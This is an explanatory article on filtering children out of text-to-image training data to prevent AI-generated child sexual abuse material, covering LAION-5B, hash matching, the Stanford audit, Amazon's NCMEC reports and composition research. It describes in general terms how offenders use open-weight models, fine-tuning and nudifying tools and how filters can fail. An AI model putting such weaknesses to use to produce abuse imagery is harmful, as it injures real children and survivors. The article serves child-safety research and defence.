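# Removing images of children from text-to-image training data to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material

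## Text-to-image models and the proposal to remove children from their training data

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures from the web, many of which show children. Some people use the models to make sexual images of children, a problem that child-protection bodies began to report in 2023. Many defences act on the finished model, for instance by refusing certain prompts. Some child-safety organisations and developers favour removing the pictures of children before training, so that the finished model cannot depict a child at all.

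### How the models work

Text-to-image models are trained on image-caption datasets, which are collections of images (or links to them), each paired with text from the same web page. This text is often the "alt text" that web authors write for readers who cannot see the image. LAION-5B, a widely used public dataset, has about five billion such pairs.

A text-to-image model usually has three parts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studies the Stable Diffusion 1.x family, in which a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An autoencoder compresses images into much smaller arrays of numbers and can expand such arrays back into images. The denoising network sits between these two parts, does most of the computation, and learns to connect text with pictures.

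In outline, the training software takes an image from the dataset, compresses it with the autoencoder and adds random noise, similar to television static. The denoising network receives the noisy version and the encoded caption, and estimates what noise was added. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error slightly. After enough repetitions, the network has learned which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words.

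To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt, and the autoencoder expands the result into a full image. The image x therefore depends on both the prompt p and the random starting noise z, written x = M(p, z) for a model M. The same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture. A prompt that doesn't produce an unwanted image on the first try may produce one on the tenth, so a useful safety test measures how many tries it takes.

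Because training all three parts is expensive, developers usually take the text encoder and autoencoder ready-made and train only the denoising network from scratch. If they remove children from the new dataset, the denoising network trains on no pictures of children, but the text encoder may still retain what it learned about the word "child" from other data. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, replaces the older type of denoising network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Creţu and colleagues trained only the older type, but they expect filtering to have a similar effect on both because it changes only the data.

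### What the terms cover

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is in US law any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. "Child pornography" is an older name for it. The advice in ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025) is to drop that phrase, because sexualised material depicting children is itself a form of child sexual abuse. (ECPAT is an international network of organisations that work against the sexual exploitation of children.)

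AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has produced or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering images and videos made entirely by generative AI or with its help. The foundation is a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, gets it taken down, and has legal permission to view and keep it.

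AI-generated child sexual abuse material ranges from wholly synthetic pictures of children who do not exist to ordinary photographs of real children altered with a "nudifying" tool, which replaces the clothing with a synthetic naked body. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) includes both, but notes that some writers reserve "AI-generated" for the first and call the second "AI-manipulated". The difference matters for filtering because in the second case the user supplies the child's picture and the model only has to generate the naked body.

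Countries differ on whether fictional depictions of child sexual abuse, such as drawings and cartoons, are legal, and this affects the status of some AI-generated images. British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph, and prohibits non-photographic images under a separate statute. In the United States, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, federal prosecutors can use the CSAM laws when an image depicts a real child, but must rely on obscenity law when it is entirely synthetic. One US district court has held that the Constitution may protect private possession of entirely synthetic images. Some EU member states do not outlaw AI-generated CSAM at all.

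### Who is harmed

The most direct harm falls on children whose likeness appears in the images. A few ordinary photographs from social media can be enough to make them, so the maker may never have met the child. A faked image can cause the same distress and damage to reputation as a real one. In Britain, children can ask a service named Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. They filed 420 reports of images they believed to be faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing, so the number of reports involving AI may be lower.

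Survivors of past abuse are a second group. Offenders use a model to make new images from existing photographs of a known victim. The new images are often more extreme, and are sometimes made decades after the abuse ended. Before these tools existed, nearly 70% of survivors in a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen their images.

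Synthetic images also slow investigations and make them less certain. An officer who opens an abuse image needs to know whether there is a child to rescue. If the officer mistakes a synthetic image for a photograph, police search for a child who does not exist, while the opposite mistake leaves a real child in danger. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the pictured event never happened. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes the "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated.

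Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the argument that wholly synthetic images are harmless, or even useful as a substitute for images of real abuse. They argue that such material can make abuse seem normal and can draw in people who would otherwise not have offended, partly because it seems safe. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the harm to identifiable children, and they present much of this harm as a risk, drawing on theories of offending and on research that predates these models. But there is also no good evidence for the substitution argument, and it doesn't address the harm to children whose faces appear in the images.

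### How much there is

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly average was about 2.8 times as high.

The comparison makes the rise look steeper than it does over a longer period, because 2025 was a low year for still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them in 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. In 2025 there were 3,443 videos, over 40% of that year's total. Still images therefore fell by roughly a third in 2025, while images and videos combined rose by 14%, the figure that Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Analysts at the foundation suspect that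 some offenders switched to video once good open-source video models came out, though the foundation does not record this. The half-year figure for 2026 excludes videos, but it is high even compared with 2024, at about nine-tenths of the still images for that whole year.

The count covers items that analysts found and judged illegal under British law, so it depends on where they looked and what the public reported. It doesn't measure the number of victims, since one child may appear in many images and some of the children do not exist. It also misses material that stays on private computers or moves through encrypted channels, which the Internet Watch Foundation believes is a substantial share. The foundation's figures differ slightly, as its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025 and the later comparison gives 4,512. The same page reports that AI-generated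 images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the foundation acted on that year. The totals are not broken down by model, so they don't show how many images a filter on training data would have prevented.

Such counts can be badly misleading. In 2025, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tip line for online child exploitation, received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. After Bloomberg investigated Amazon's first several hundred thousand reports, a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained that they concerned known abuse photographs of real children, not AI-generated images. Amazon had found copies of these photographs in data it meant to train models on, using hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Just over 7,000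 of the 1.5 million reports, under half a percent, concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM.

### Composition, and the proposal that follows from it

Removing known abuse photographs from training data is necessary, and hardly anyone disputes it, but a model may be able to generate abuse imagery without them. Models can often combine things that never appear together in their training data, an ability researchers call composition. For example, a model trained on thousands of photographs of lighthouses and thousands of photographs of knitwear, but none of a knitted lighthouse, can often still produce a lighthouse made of wool, because it learned the shape from one set and the texture from the other and can apply both at once. Composition is a large part of what makes these models useful, since people mostly ask for pictures that do not exist yet.

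The legal definition of CSAM requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A web-scale dataset can contain children in family photographs and sexually explicit conduct in adult pornography. A model trained on both may be able to combine them even if its developer has removed every abuse image.

The proposal is to prevent the combination by removing images of children from the training data. Before training, the developer searches the dataset for every image that shows a person under 18 and deletes it along with its caption. A model trained on the remaining data may learn what adults look like and, if the developer has kept sexual images, what sexual activity looks like. But it gets no examples of children, so it should be unable to place a child in a sexual image. This is called child filtering, a form of concept filtering in which the concept is any person under 18. Thorn,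 a US non-profit that builds child-safety technology, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend it for datasets that also contain adult sexual content. A developer could instead remove the sexual content and keep the images of children.

The reasoning is attractive because the safeguard would limit what the model can do, so it wouldn't depend on catching each bad request. But it rests on three assumptions that researchers can test: that the search finds nearly all the children among billions of images, that the model can't learn to generate a convincing child from the few that are missed or from pictures of young adults, and that nobody trains the model to depict children afterwards.

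### Closed-weight and open-weight models

How much that last assumption matters depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed-weight model, such as Midjourney, the weights (the trained network's parameters) stay on the company's servers. Users send prompts and get images back. The company can refuse a prompt, check an image before delivering it, keep records and close an account.

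Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as the main Stable Diffusion releases, and run the model offline on their own computer. Many writers call these models "open-source", though that term strictly refers to the code. Researchers, artists and small companies benefit from this access. But the developer cannot see the prompts or recall the copies, and users can switch off a content filter that came with the model. They can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new images.

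*Generative ML and CSAM*, an early paper from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, described how people were already using the open-source techniques behind increasingly realistic adult images to produce CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that offenders still prefer open models. On some of the dark-web forums it monitors, members warn one another against using commercial online services because the companies could trace their activity.

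A filter therefore has to meet a different standard for each kind of release, which Creţu and colleagues define by the time an attacker would need. For a closed-weight model, filtering works if a user would need an impractically large number of prompts to get the unwanted image. Users can alter an open-weight model before prompting it, so filtering works only if restoring the missing ability would take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. The distinction is not absolute, because some companies sell fine-tuning on models whose weights they keep private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Those companies can at least inspect the images that customers upload for training.

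## How images of children enter web-scraped datasets

Pictures of children get into training data along with other images from the web because the software that collects images doesn't check who is in them. The LAION-5B dataset is the best example to study because its makers published both their method and the result. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022, and developers trained the first Stable Diffusion models on parts of it.

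### The pipeline behind LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes a dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The organisation that runs the archive has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month, with around three billion pages in each recent one. LAION's software went through the code of the archived pages and picked out every image that had alt text, along with its address. Images of children enter at this step because family blogs, school news pages and newspaper reports on sports days can all contain images with alt text, and the software treated them like any other images.

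About 300 small cloud computers then fetched the pictures. Each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, for a combined 3,000 to 5,000 links a second. The software dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, as well as files that looked malicious, too large or redundant, but none of these checks depended on what the picture showed.

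The next step did examine content, but only to test whether the text matched the image. It used CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a picture and a fitting description get similar embeddings. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v, the software computed the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. About 90% of the original 50 billion images failed, which left just under 6 billion. The test tends to favour photographs that somebody has described, so a snapshot of a toddler with a cake, captioned with a few words about a birthday, has a good chance of passing.

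As a last step, LAION scored the images automatically with a classifier that uses an image's CLIP embedding to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the image is to be sexual. LAION collected 682,000 images to train it, in five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, pornography, pornographic drawings and suggestive pictures. None of the categories concerns age. An early version caught 96% of the sexual images in a test set and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. About 3% of images in the finished dataset counted as sexual. LAION deleted images that its filters flagged as illegal, but it kept the rest and published the scores so that users could decide what to exclude. An ordinary photograph of a child should get a low score and therefore stay in the dataset.

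LAION released a list that gives each image's web address, alt text, dimensions, similarity score and safety scores, but not the image itself. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images from the original websites, which takes about a week on ten machines. If a parent deletes a photograph from a blog, the link stops working for later users, but people who already downloaded the photograph still have it.

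Volunteers wrote and ran the software, and LAION hired nobody to look through the images. Checking them all by hand would hardly have been feasible. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, one person would need 781 years of full-time work to look at every image in LAION-5B for one second each.

LAION did not notify the people in the pictures. It relied on each site's robots.txt file, where the owner lists pages that crawlers should skip, and treated this as consent to the crawl. A school can give this consent for its website, but its pupils have no say in it. Schuhmann and colleagues concede in the dataset's documentation that people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload. They also restrict the dataset to research and strongly warn against building products on it, but developers largely ignored the warning.

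### How many of the images show a child

Researchers have measured the share of images that show a child in two smaller datasets, both made from web images and their alt text. One is CC3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million images with cleaned-up captions, which Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) studied in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. About 2.27 million of the images could still be downloaded in September 2024, and an object detector found people in 42% of those. Two researchers then labelled a random sample of 10,000 images with people by hand. Of the images on which they agreed, 16.9% showed a child. Multiplying the two shares (0.42 × 0.169) gives an estimate of about 7% for all the downloadable images.

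The annotators judged age by appearance and counted drawings, statues and partly visible bodies as well as photographs. The true share of images showing children is probably a little above 7%, because the detector will have missed some people and the calculation assumes that every image in which it found no one contains no children.

For the second measurement, Creţu and colleagues labelled 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION's earlier 400-million-pair dataset, LAION-400M, containing images in which software had detected a human face. A child appeared in 237 of them, or 11.9% of those on which the annotators agreed. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The share is higher than in CC3M, as one would expect from a dataset selected for faces.

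Neither percentage applies directly to LAION-5B, which has many product shots and much messier captions. But the number of images of children is large under any plausible assumption. If 7% of the 2.3 billion English-language pairs showed a child, that would be about 160 million images, and even 1% would be 23 million.

Many of these pictures have captions that don't suggest a child is present. Kireev and colleagues found children in images whose captions mentioned only athletes at a stadium, an actor at a premiere or a whale washed up on a beach. Birhane and Prabhu had found the same problem in ImageNet, an older collection that sorts its pictures into named classes. Their paper *Large image datasets* (2020) lists 30 classes that contain infants or children, including "screwdriver", "sunscreen" and "computer keyboard". A developer therefore can't keep children out just by skipping pages about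 children, and a person or program must examine the pictures.

### Children who can be identified

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children through the links in LAION-5B. A month later Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photographs of Australian children. Each investigation covered less than 0.0001% of the dataset (fewer than 5,850 entries). The photographs show what kind of picture the crawl collected, but they are weak evidence of what share of the dataset shows Brazilian or Australian children, because the organisation does not describe the entries it checked as a random sample.

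The photographs cover the whole of childhood, from births to birthday parties, classroom presentations and school carnivals. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name. The caption of one Australian photograph gave two boys' full names, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch could find no information about the boys elsewhere on the internet. Families had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs years before LAION-5B existed. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One image came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of the site's search results.

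Many of these pictures were public only in that a crawler could reach them. Few people had seen them, and an ordinary web search did not seem to find them. The exposure can start before birth. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds and found thousands of pieces of private information in them, such as names and locations.

LAION confirmed that the children's photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on the data could reproduce personal information word for word or pixel for pixel. It also argued that children and their guardians could best protect themselves by taking the pictures off the internet, since deleting a link from the dataset leaves the picture online. That argument has merit, but it is little help to a family that doesn't know a photograph has been collected,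 or whose school or photographer posted it. Human Rights Watch (2024) told a UN committee that, as of mid-August, LAION had still not confirmed the removal.

The published totals differ because they are counts of different things. The two news releases give a total of 360 photographs. LAION (2024) counted links, and says that Human Rights Watch sent it 399 of them in two batches of 41 and 358. When Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the pictures were no longer in the new version of the dataset, it counted children: 362 Australians and 358 Brazilians, or 720 together. One photograph can show several children and can appear at several web addresses, so the three totals are compatible, though neither organisation explains how they relate. The organisations do disagree on one point, as LAION maintains that many of the 399 links led to nothing sensitive and that it removed them all as a precaution.

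The same problem affects datasets much smaller than LAION's. In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) hand-picked 1,364 pictures of identifiable children in different settings from #PraCegoVer, a research dataset of 272,245 images with Portuguese captions. They chose these pictures to build a test set, so the number is not an estimate of how common such pictures are. They also worked with 100,000 images from Open Images V7, a widely used research collection, and found its existing annotations inconsistent.

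Caetano and colleagues want developers to remove images of children regardless of what the images show, because the children never consented and because names, places and dates make it possible to track them. This privacy concern leads to a different filter from the one child filtering needs. Even the strictest version of their filter keeps cartoons and pictures of children facing away from the camera, since nobody can trace a child from such a picture. A model could still learn from those pictures what a child's body looks like, so a dataset filtered for privacy may still contain many images that child filtering would need to remove.

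### Abuse images and hash matching

Images of child sexual abuse are a separate problem, and there are far fewer of them than ordinary images of children. Developers look for them mainly by hash matching. When analysts at organisations such as NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm that an image shows abuse, they compute its digital fingerprint, or hash, and add it to a list. Developers then compute the hash of every file in a dataset and check for matches on these lists. This lets them search without viewing the images, which most US institutions may not legally do even for verification, according to a 404 Media article in the AI Incident Database.

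There are two kinds of fingerprint. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files have the same hash, but if a website shrinks the picture or saves it again at lower quality, the hash changes completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets nearly the same fingerprint as the original. The software counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their fingerprints is below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures that look similar.

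Both kinds miss any image that nobody has yet found, assessed and added to a list. If an abuser took a photograph last month, or has only ever shared it privately, there is no fingerprint to match and the photograph passes as harmless. Newly generated synthetic images are also missing from the lists, so hash lists will probably catch little of the AI-generated CSAM that future crawls may pick up.

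### Thiel's audit of LAION-5B

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which is independent of LAION, ran the first large search for abuse images in LAION-5B. The Observatory's David Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began around September 2023, after a third party noticed suspicious content and failed to get anyone to act on it. Some developers had been using online forums to point out such images since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

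In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined four methods of finding abuse material. He used perceptual matching with PhotoDNA, cryptographic matching against lists of known material, nearest-neighbour searches for images with embeddings close to that of a given image, and machine-learning classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. The last two methods can find images that are on no list, and outside organisations verified new candidates found this way. The Stanford team viewed none of the abuse material. It reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian centre confirmed them where it could (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The material came from sources including mainstream social media sites and popular adult video sites.

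404 Media reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The validated count is best read as a minimum. About one in every 1.8 million entries in LAION-5B was suspected, and about one in 5.8 million was validated. If only 1% of the dataset showed a child, there would be some 18,000 ordinary images of children for each suspected abuse image. Deleting all 3,226 would therefore hardly change what a model learns about the appearance of children. The reason to delete them is that each may record a crime against a child, and a model may learn from it directly.

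LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the audit was published. This stopped new downloads from LAION, but other people already had copies of the image links, and many had the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that a dataset is hard to clean up when no central body hosts the images.

### The Re-LAION-5B clean-up

LAION published a revised dataset of about 5.5 billion pairs, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. For the revision, it obtained 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation and 3,114 from Thiel. It compared these with cryptographic hashes of the images in LAION-5B and removed 2,236 links. LAION did not need to download any pictures, because it had computed the hashes in early 2023, after a study showed that an attacker could slip altered images into a dataset that consists of links.

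Of the 2,236 links removed, the Canadian list matched 1,129, Thiel's 1,714 and the Internet Watch Foundation's only 18. These add up to more than 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list, although LAION doesn't explain this. The two charities' lists matched at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the fingerprints from Thiel's audit. Some of those may have been wrongly suspected, but a developer who relied on the 16.2 million fingerprints alone would have left them all in. A developer with only the Internet Watch Foundation's list would have removed 18 links and might have thought the dataset was clean.

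LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and says this refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands. It adds that most of the links beyond Thiel's 1,008 are very likely dead, because he had used the same Canadian data and validated only 1,008 as live. The bound is much weaker than it sounds. It covers only images that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024, so it doesn't limit how much uncatalogued material the dataset could have linked to. LAION's comparison also used cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed even a known image if a website had resized it.

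LAION also objected that it heard about the audit from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the Stanford team had known of the links for weeks or months. It argues that earlier notice would have let it take the links down sooner. This complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. But Thiel describes an outside party who could get no action, which suggests that earlier warnings had also failed, though he doesn't say whom that party had contacted.

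Because hash lists miss unknown images, LAION also removed entries by safety score. It released two versions, which differ in how much sexual content they keep:

| Version | What LAION removed by score | Entries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | Score above 0.95, if keyword filters also flagged the text | about 65 million (1.1%) |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | Also most other sexual images, with a score above 0.45 | about 176 million (3.0%) |

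LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because the overwhelming majority of the matched abuse images scored above 0.99. Thiel supplied separate fingerprints for 92 images that scored below 0.95. Owners of old copies can compare them with the new version and delete whatever is missing. Because the few thousand suspect links are mixed in with tens of millions of other removed entries, the comparison doesn't reveal which links are suspect.

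Both versions still contain family, school and news photographs of children, except for the links that Human Rights Watch reported. The research version also keeps a good deal of adult sexual content, so a model trained on it could still learn both of the concepts it would need to combine to generate abuse material. The clean-up doesn't affect models already trained on the old dataset.

### Amazon's scans and the NCMEC figures

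Outsiders could audit LAION-5B because it is open. Most companies keep their training data private, so the public learns about abuse images in it mainly from reports to NCMEC. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. They rose to 1.5 million in 2025, and most of that increase came from Amazon's scans of its own training data. Other companies filed a little over 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data that year.

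According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the New York Times reported in July 2025 that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of that year, but not what they concerned. Bloomberg first revealed in January 2026 that they came from scans of training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that child-safety officials were frustrated because Amazon had not disclosed where the images came from. The reports were nearly useless to investigators, and Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that they included neither the file nor its hash. The best available explanation at the time was that Amazon had found copies of known abuse photographs, though a company spokesperson had already admitted that an "over-inclusive threshold" caused many false positives.

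Almost all of the flagged items turned out to be false positives. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the US Senate's judiciary committee, that its staff had reviewed 1,098,047 flagged items and confirmed 4,376 as abuse images or videos. Amazon withdrew its reports of the other 99.6%. The largest apparent discovery of abuse material in AI training data therefore shrank to a number not far from Thiel's 3,226. Amazon says it had scanned billions of items from the public web, so the confirmed rate is roughly comparable to LAION-5B's, at about one in a million or lower.

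Even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than real finds when the material it looks for is this rare. Amazon gives no exact total for its scans, but if it checked five billion files, 1.09 million false alarms would mean that it wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of them. Amazon deleted every flagged file before training its models, and losing a million harmless files out of billions makes little difference to the training data. The false alarms did damage because Amazon sent every match to NCMEC without having a person check it first.

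Without Amazon's reports, the 1.5 million total for 2025 falls to about 400,000, which is still about six times the 2024 total. The largest group that NCMEC describes, more than 145,000 reports, concerns people who used AI tools on existing abuse files. At least 133,000 other reports don't include information on how AI was involved. Amazon says it substantially reduced its false positive rate in 2026 and will include usable details in future reports.

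## Choosing what to remove: abuse images, sexual content or children

Besides deleting known abuse images, a developer can remove sexual content, images of children, both, or all images of people.

### What concept filtering means

Developers have mostly filtered their data by rules of thumb, which makes it hard to work out why a filter failed. Creţu and colleagues therefore formally defined a concept c as a yes-or-no property. A labelling function L_c returns "true" if an image x shows something with that property and "false" otherwise. For example, the concept "child" is the property of being a person under 18, and "wearing glasses" is the property of having glasses on the face.

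A dataset D consists of pairs, each with an image x and a caption t. The developer picks a set of concepts to remove, C′, and finds every pair whose image shows at least one of them:

D_C′ = {(x, t) in D : L_c(x) = true for some c in C′}

The model then trains on the filtered dataset, D \ D_C′, which is D without those pairs. The rule applies to whole images, so a photograph of a stadium crowd must be removed if one spectator is a child.

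A developer can remove a different concept from the one it wants to prevent. The unwanted concept here is AI-generated CSAM, but the set of removed concepts, C′, might contain "child", "sexually explicit conduct" or "person". The filter works if a model trained on the remaining data is very difficult to use to generate the unwanted concept. A developer can therefore remove exactly the images it intended to and still fail, because the model may still be able to generate the unwanted concept from what it learned from the remaining images.

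The developer must also decide how to define the concept, how to detect it and which parts of the model to train from scratch. The definition affects how much the filter removes. Creţu and colleagues count any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of the body. They define it this broadly because a model might learn a child's shape from a sculpture and combine it with the look of skin in photographs of adults. The definition assumes a labelling function that is always right, but real detectors make mistakes, so a filtered dataset will still contain some of what the developer meant to remove.

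### Why removing abuse images is not enough

Removing CSAM is necessary, but it may not achieve much by itself. When Thiel audited LAION-5B, he cautioned that the abuse images in it did not necessarily change a model's output drastically, because the model could already combine sexual activity and children. He thought they probably still had some influence, in a passage that 404 Media quoted. He was more worried about repeated copies of the same image, which reinforce a model's representation of a specific victim. This is an expert's judgement, and measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the abuse images, which would be illegal in most places.

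Researchers have instead studied composition with harmless subjects. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, on 5,000 simple pictures of shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data covered only four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle, and three shapes that each differed from it in one property (a large red triangle, a small red circle and a large blue circle). The model received a three-digit code for shape, size and colour instead of a written prompt, so a poor text encoder could not affect the result. Classifiers then checked whether each generated picture had the right shape, size and colour.

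The models learned to draw all four missing combinations. They mastered the training examples first, and at around the 20th pass through the training data they began to produce the combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two properties, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden jump by multiplication. To draw a small blue triangle, a model needs to have learned shape, size and colour, and failing at any one of them spoils the picture. In their simplified account, the model has a probability p of learning each ability at each training step, so the probability that it has learned all n of them after t steps is

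P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If the model has an independent 50% chance of having learned each of three abilities, it has a 12.5% chance of having learned all three. At 95% each, the chance is 86%. Improving each ability can therefore make a rare combination common.

The theoretical case for concept filtering comes from the same formula. If the developer can keep one ability close to zero, the product stays close to zero however good the others are. Removing abuse images doesn't do this, because it leaves both abilities intact.

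Composition failed in another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, where the only small shapes in the training data were triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. It had not learned that size and shape are separate. A model might fail in the same way with children if it saw them in only one kind of scene, but web photographs show children in many places and activities, so this failure is unlikely to protect anyone.

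Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models. They repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties, and the pattern held only in part. Later work has studied models somewhat closer to those people use.

A combination that seems new to a large model may be somewhere in its training data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) therefore searched a text-to-image model's training captions for the combinations it tested. For a cow jumping over a candlestick, two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", and neither described such a scene. The paper presents the model's pictures for prompts of this kind as examples of generalisation. It also reports that the model's internal representations group concepts by type, with animals near other animals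 and actions near other actions. This grouping should make it easier to swap one animal for another.

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that trained diffusion models already encode combinations of elements that were absent from their training data, and that a suitable method can produce these combinations without further training. Its tests cover new combinations of familiar elements, but not elements that are wholly new to the model. Removing images of children relies on that difference, since it removes a whole element and not just one combination.

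*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested whether models trained on some combinations of visual properties could generate the others. Success depended more on the number of different combinations in the training data than on the number of images. Web-scale data is extremely varied, so deleting a few thousand images of one rare combination should do little to stop a model from generating it.

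None of these experiments involved abuse imagery, and most used far simpler pictures, but they all suggest that the ability to compose is a normal result of varied training data. OpenAI, whose image models are closed-weight, says it removes abuse and exploitation material from its training data so that a model doesn't develop the ability to produce it. It describes this as an initial step, and the evidence about composition suggests that removing this material is unlikely to be enough by itself.

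### Five possible filters

A developer can aim the filter at one half of the unwanted combination, at both halves, or at something broader still. Each option gives something up:

| What the developer removes | What this should prevent | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images only | Learning directly from records of abuse | Almost nothing |
| Sexual content | Sexual images of anyone, adult or child | Adult sexual images, and probably some art and medical pictures |
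| Children | Any picture of a child, sexual or not | Families, classrooms, children's book illustrations |
| Sexual content and children | Both of the above, with each filter covering for the other | Both of the above |
| All people | Any picture of a person | Portraits, crowds, fashion, sport |

LAION's revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, is the closest real example of removing only abuse images, though LAION also deleted some images with very high sexual-content scores as a precaution.

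**All people.** At the other extreme, OpenAI researchers removed all images of people from the training data of a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, to prevent problematic images of people in general, not only of children. Creţu and colleagues recount that the researchers afterwards could not get the model to produce any image of a person, harmful or harmless. This is the most encouraging result for concept filtering so far, but detecting people is easier than detecting children because it doesn't require estimating age.

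The GLIDE result covers only prompting by the model's own developers, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model on pictures of people. Few customers would want a model that can't draw a person. Creţu and colleagues call GLIDE far less general than any existing commercial or open model, and they use it mainly to ask whether a narrower filter could have the same effect.

**Sexual content.** In November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images, but not images of children in general, from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. It used the safety scores that LAION had published with its dataset. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content, which mostly means nudity and pornography. In a message reported in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images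 and causes protests*, he said the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW."

Many users were angry. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, argued that the new model could not match the old one after losing most of its high-quality images, because it couldn't create what it hadn't been trained on. Users also found it harder to generate celebrities or imitate particular artists, and they blamed the filter for that too. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque said that only the loss of sexual content came from cleaning the training data, and that the other changes came from how the model encodes and receives data. Stable Diffusion 2.x does use a different text encoder from 1.x, which fits his explanation. Because the complaints covered several changes at once, they are poor evidence of how much the filter itself damaged the model.

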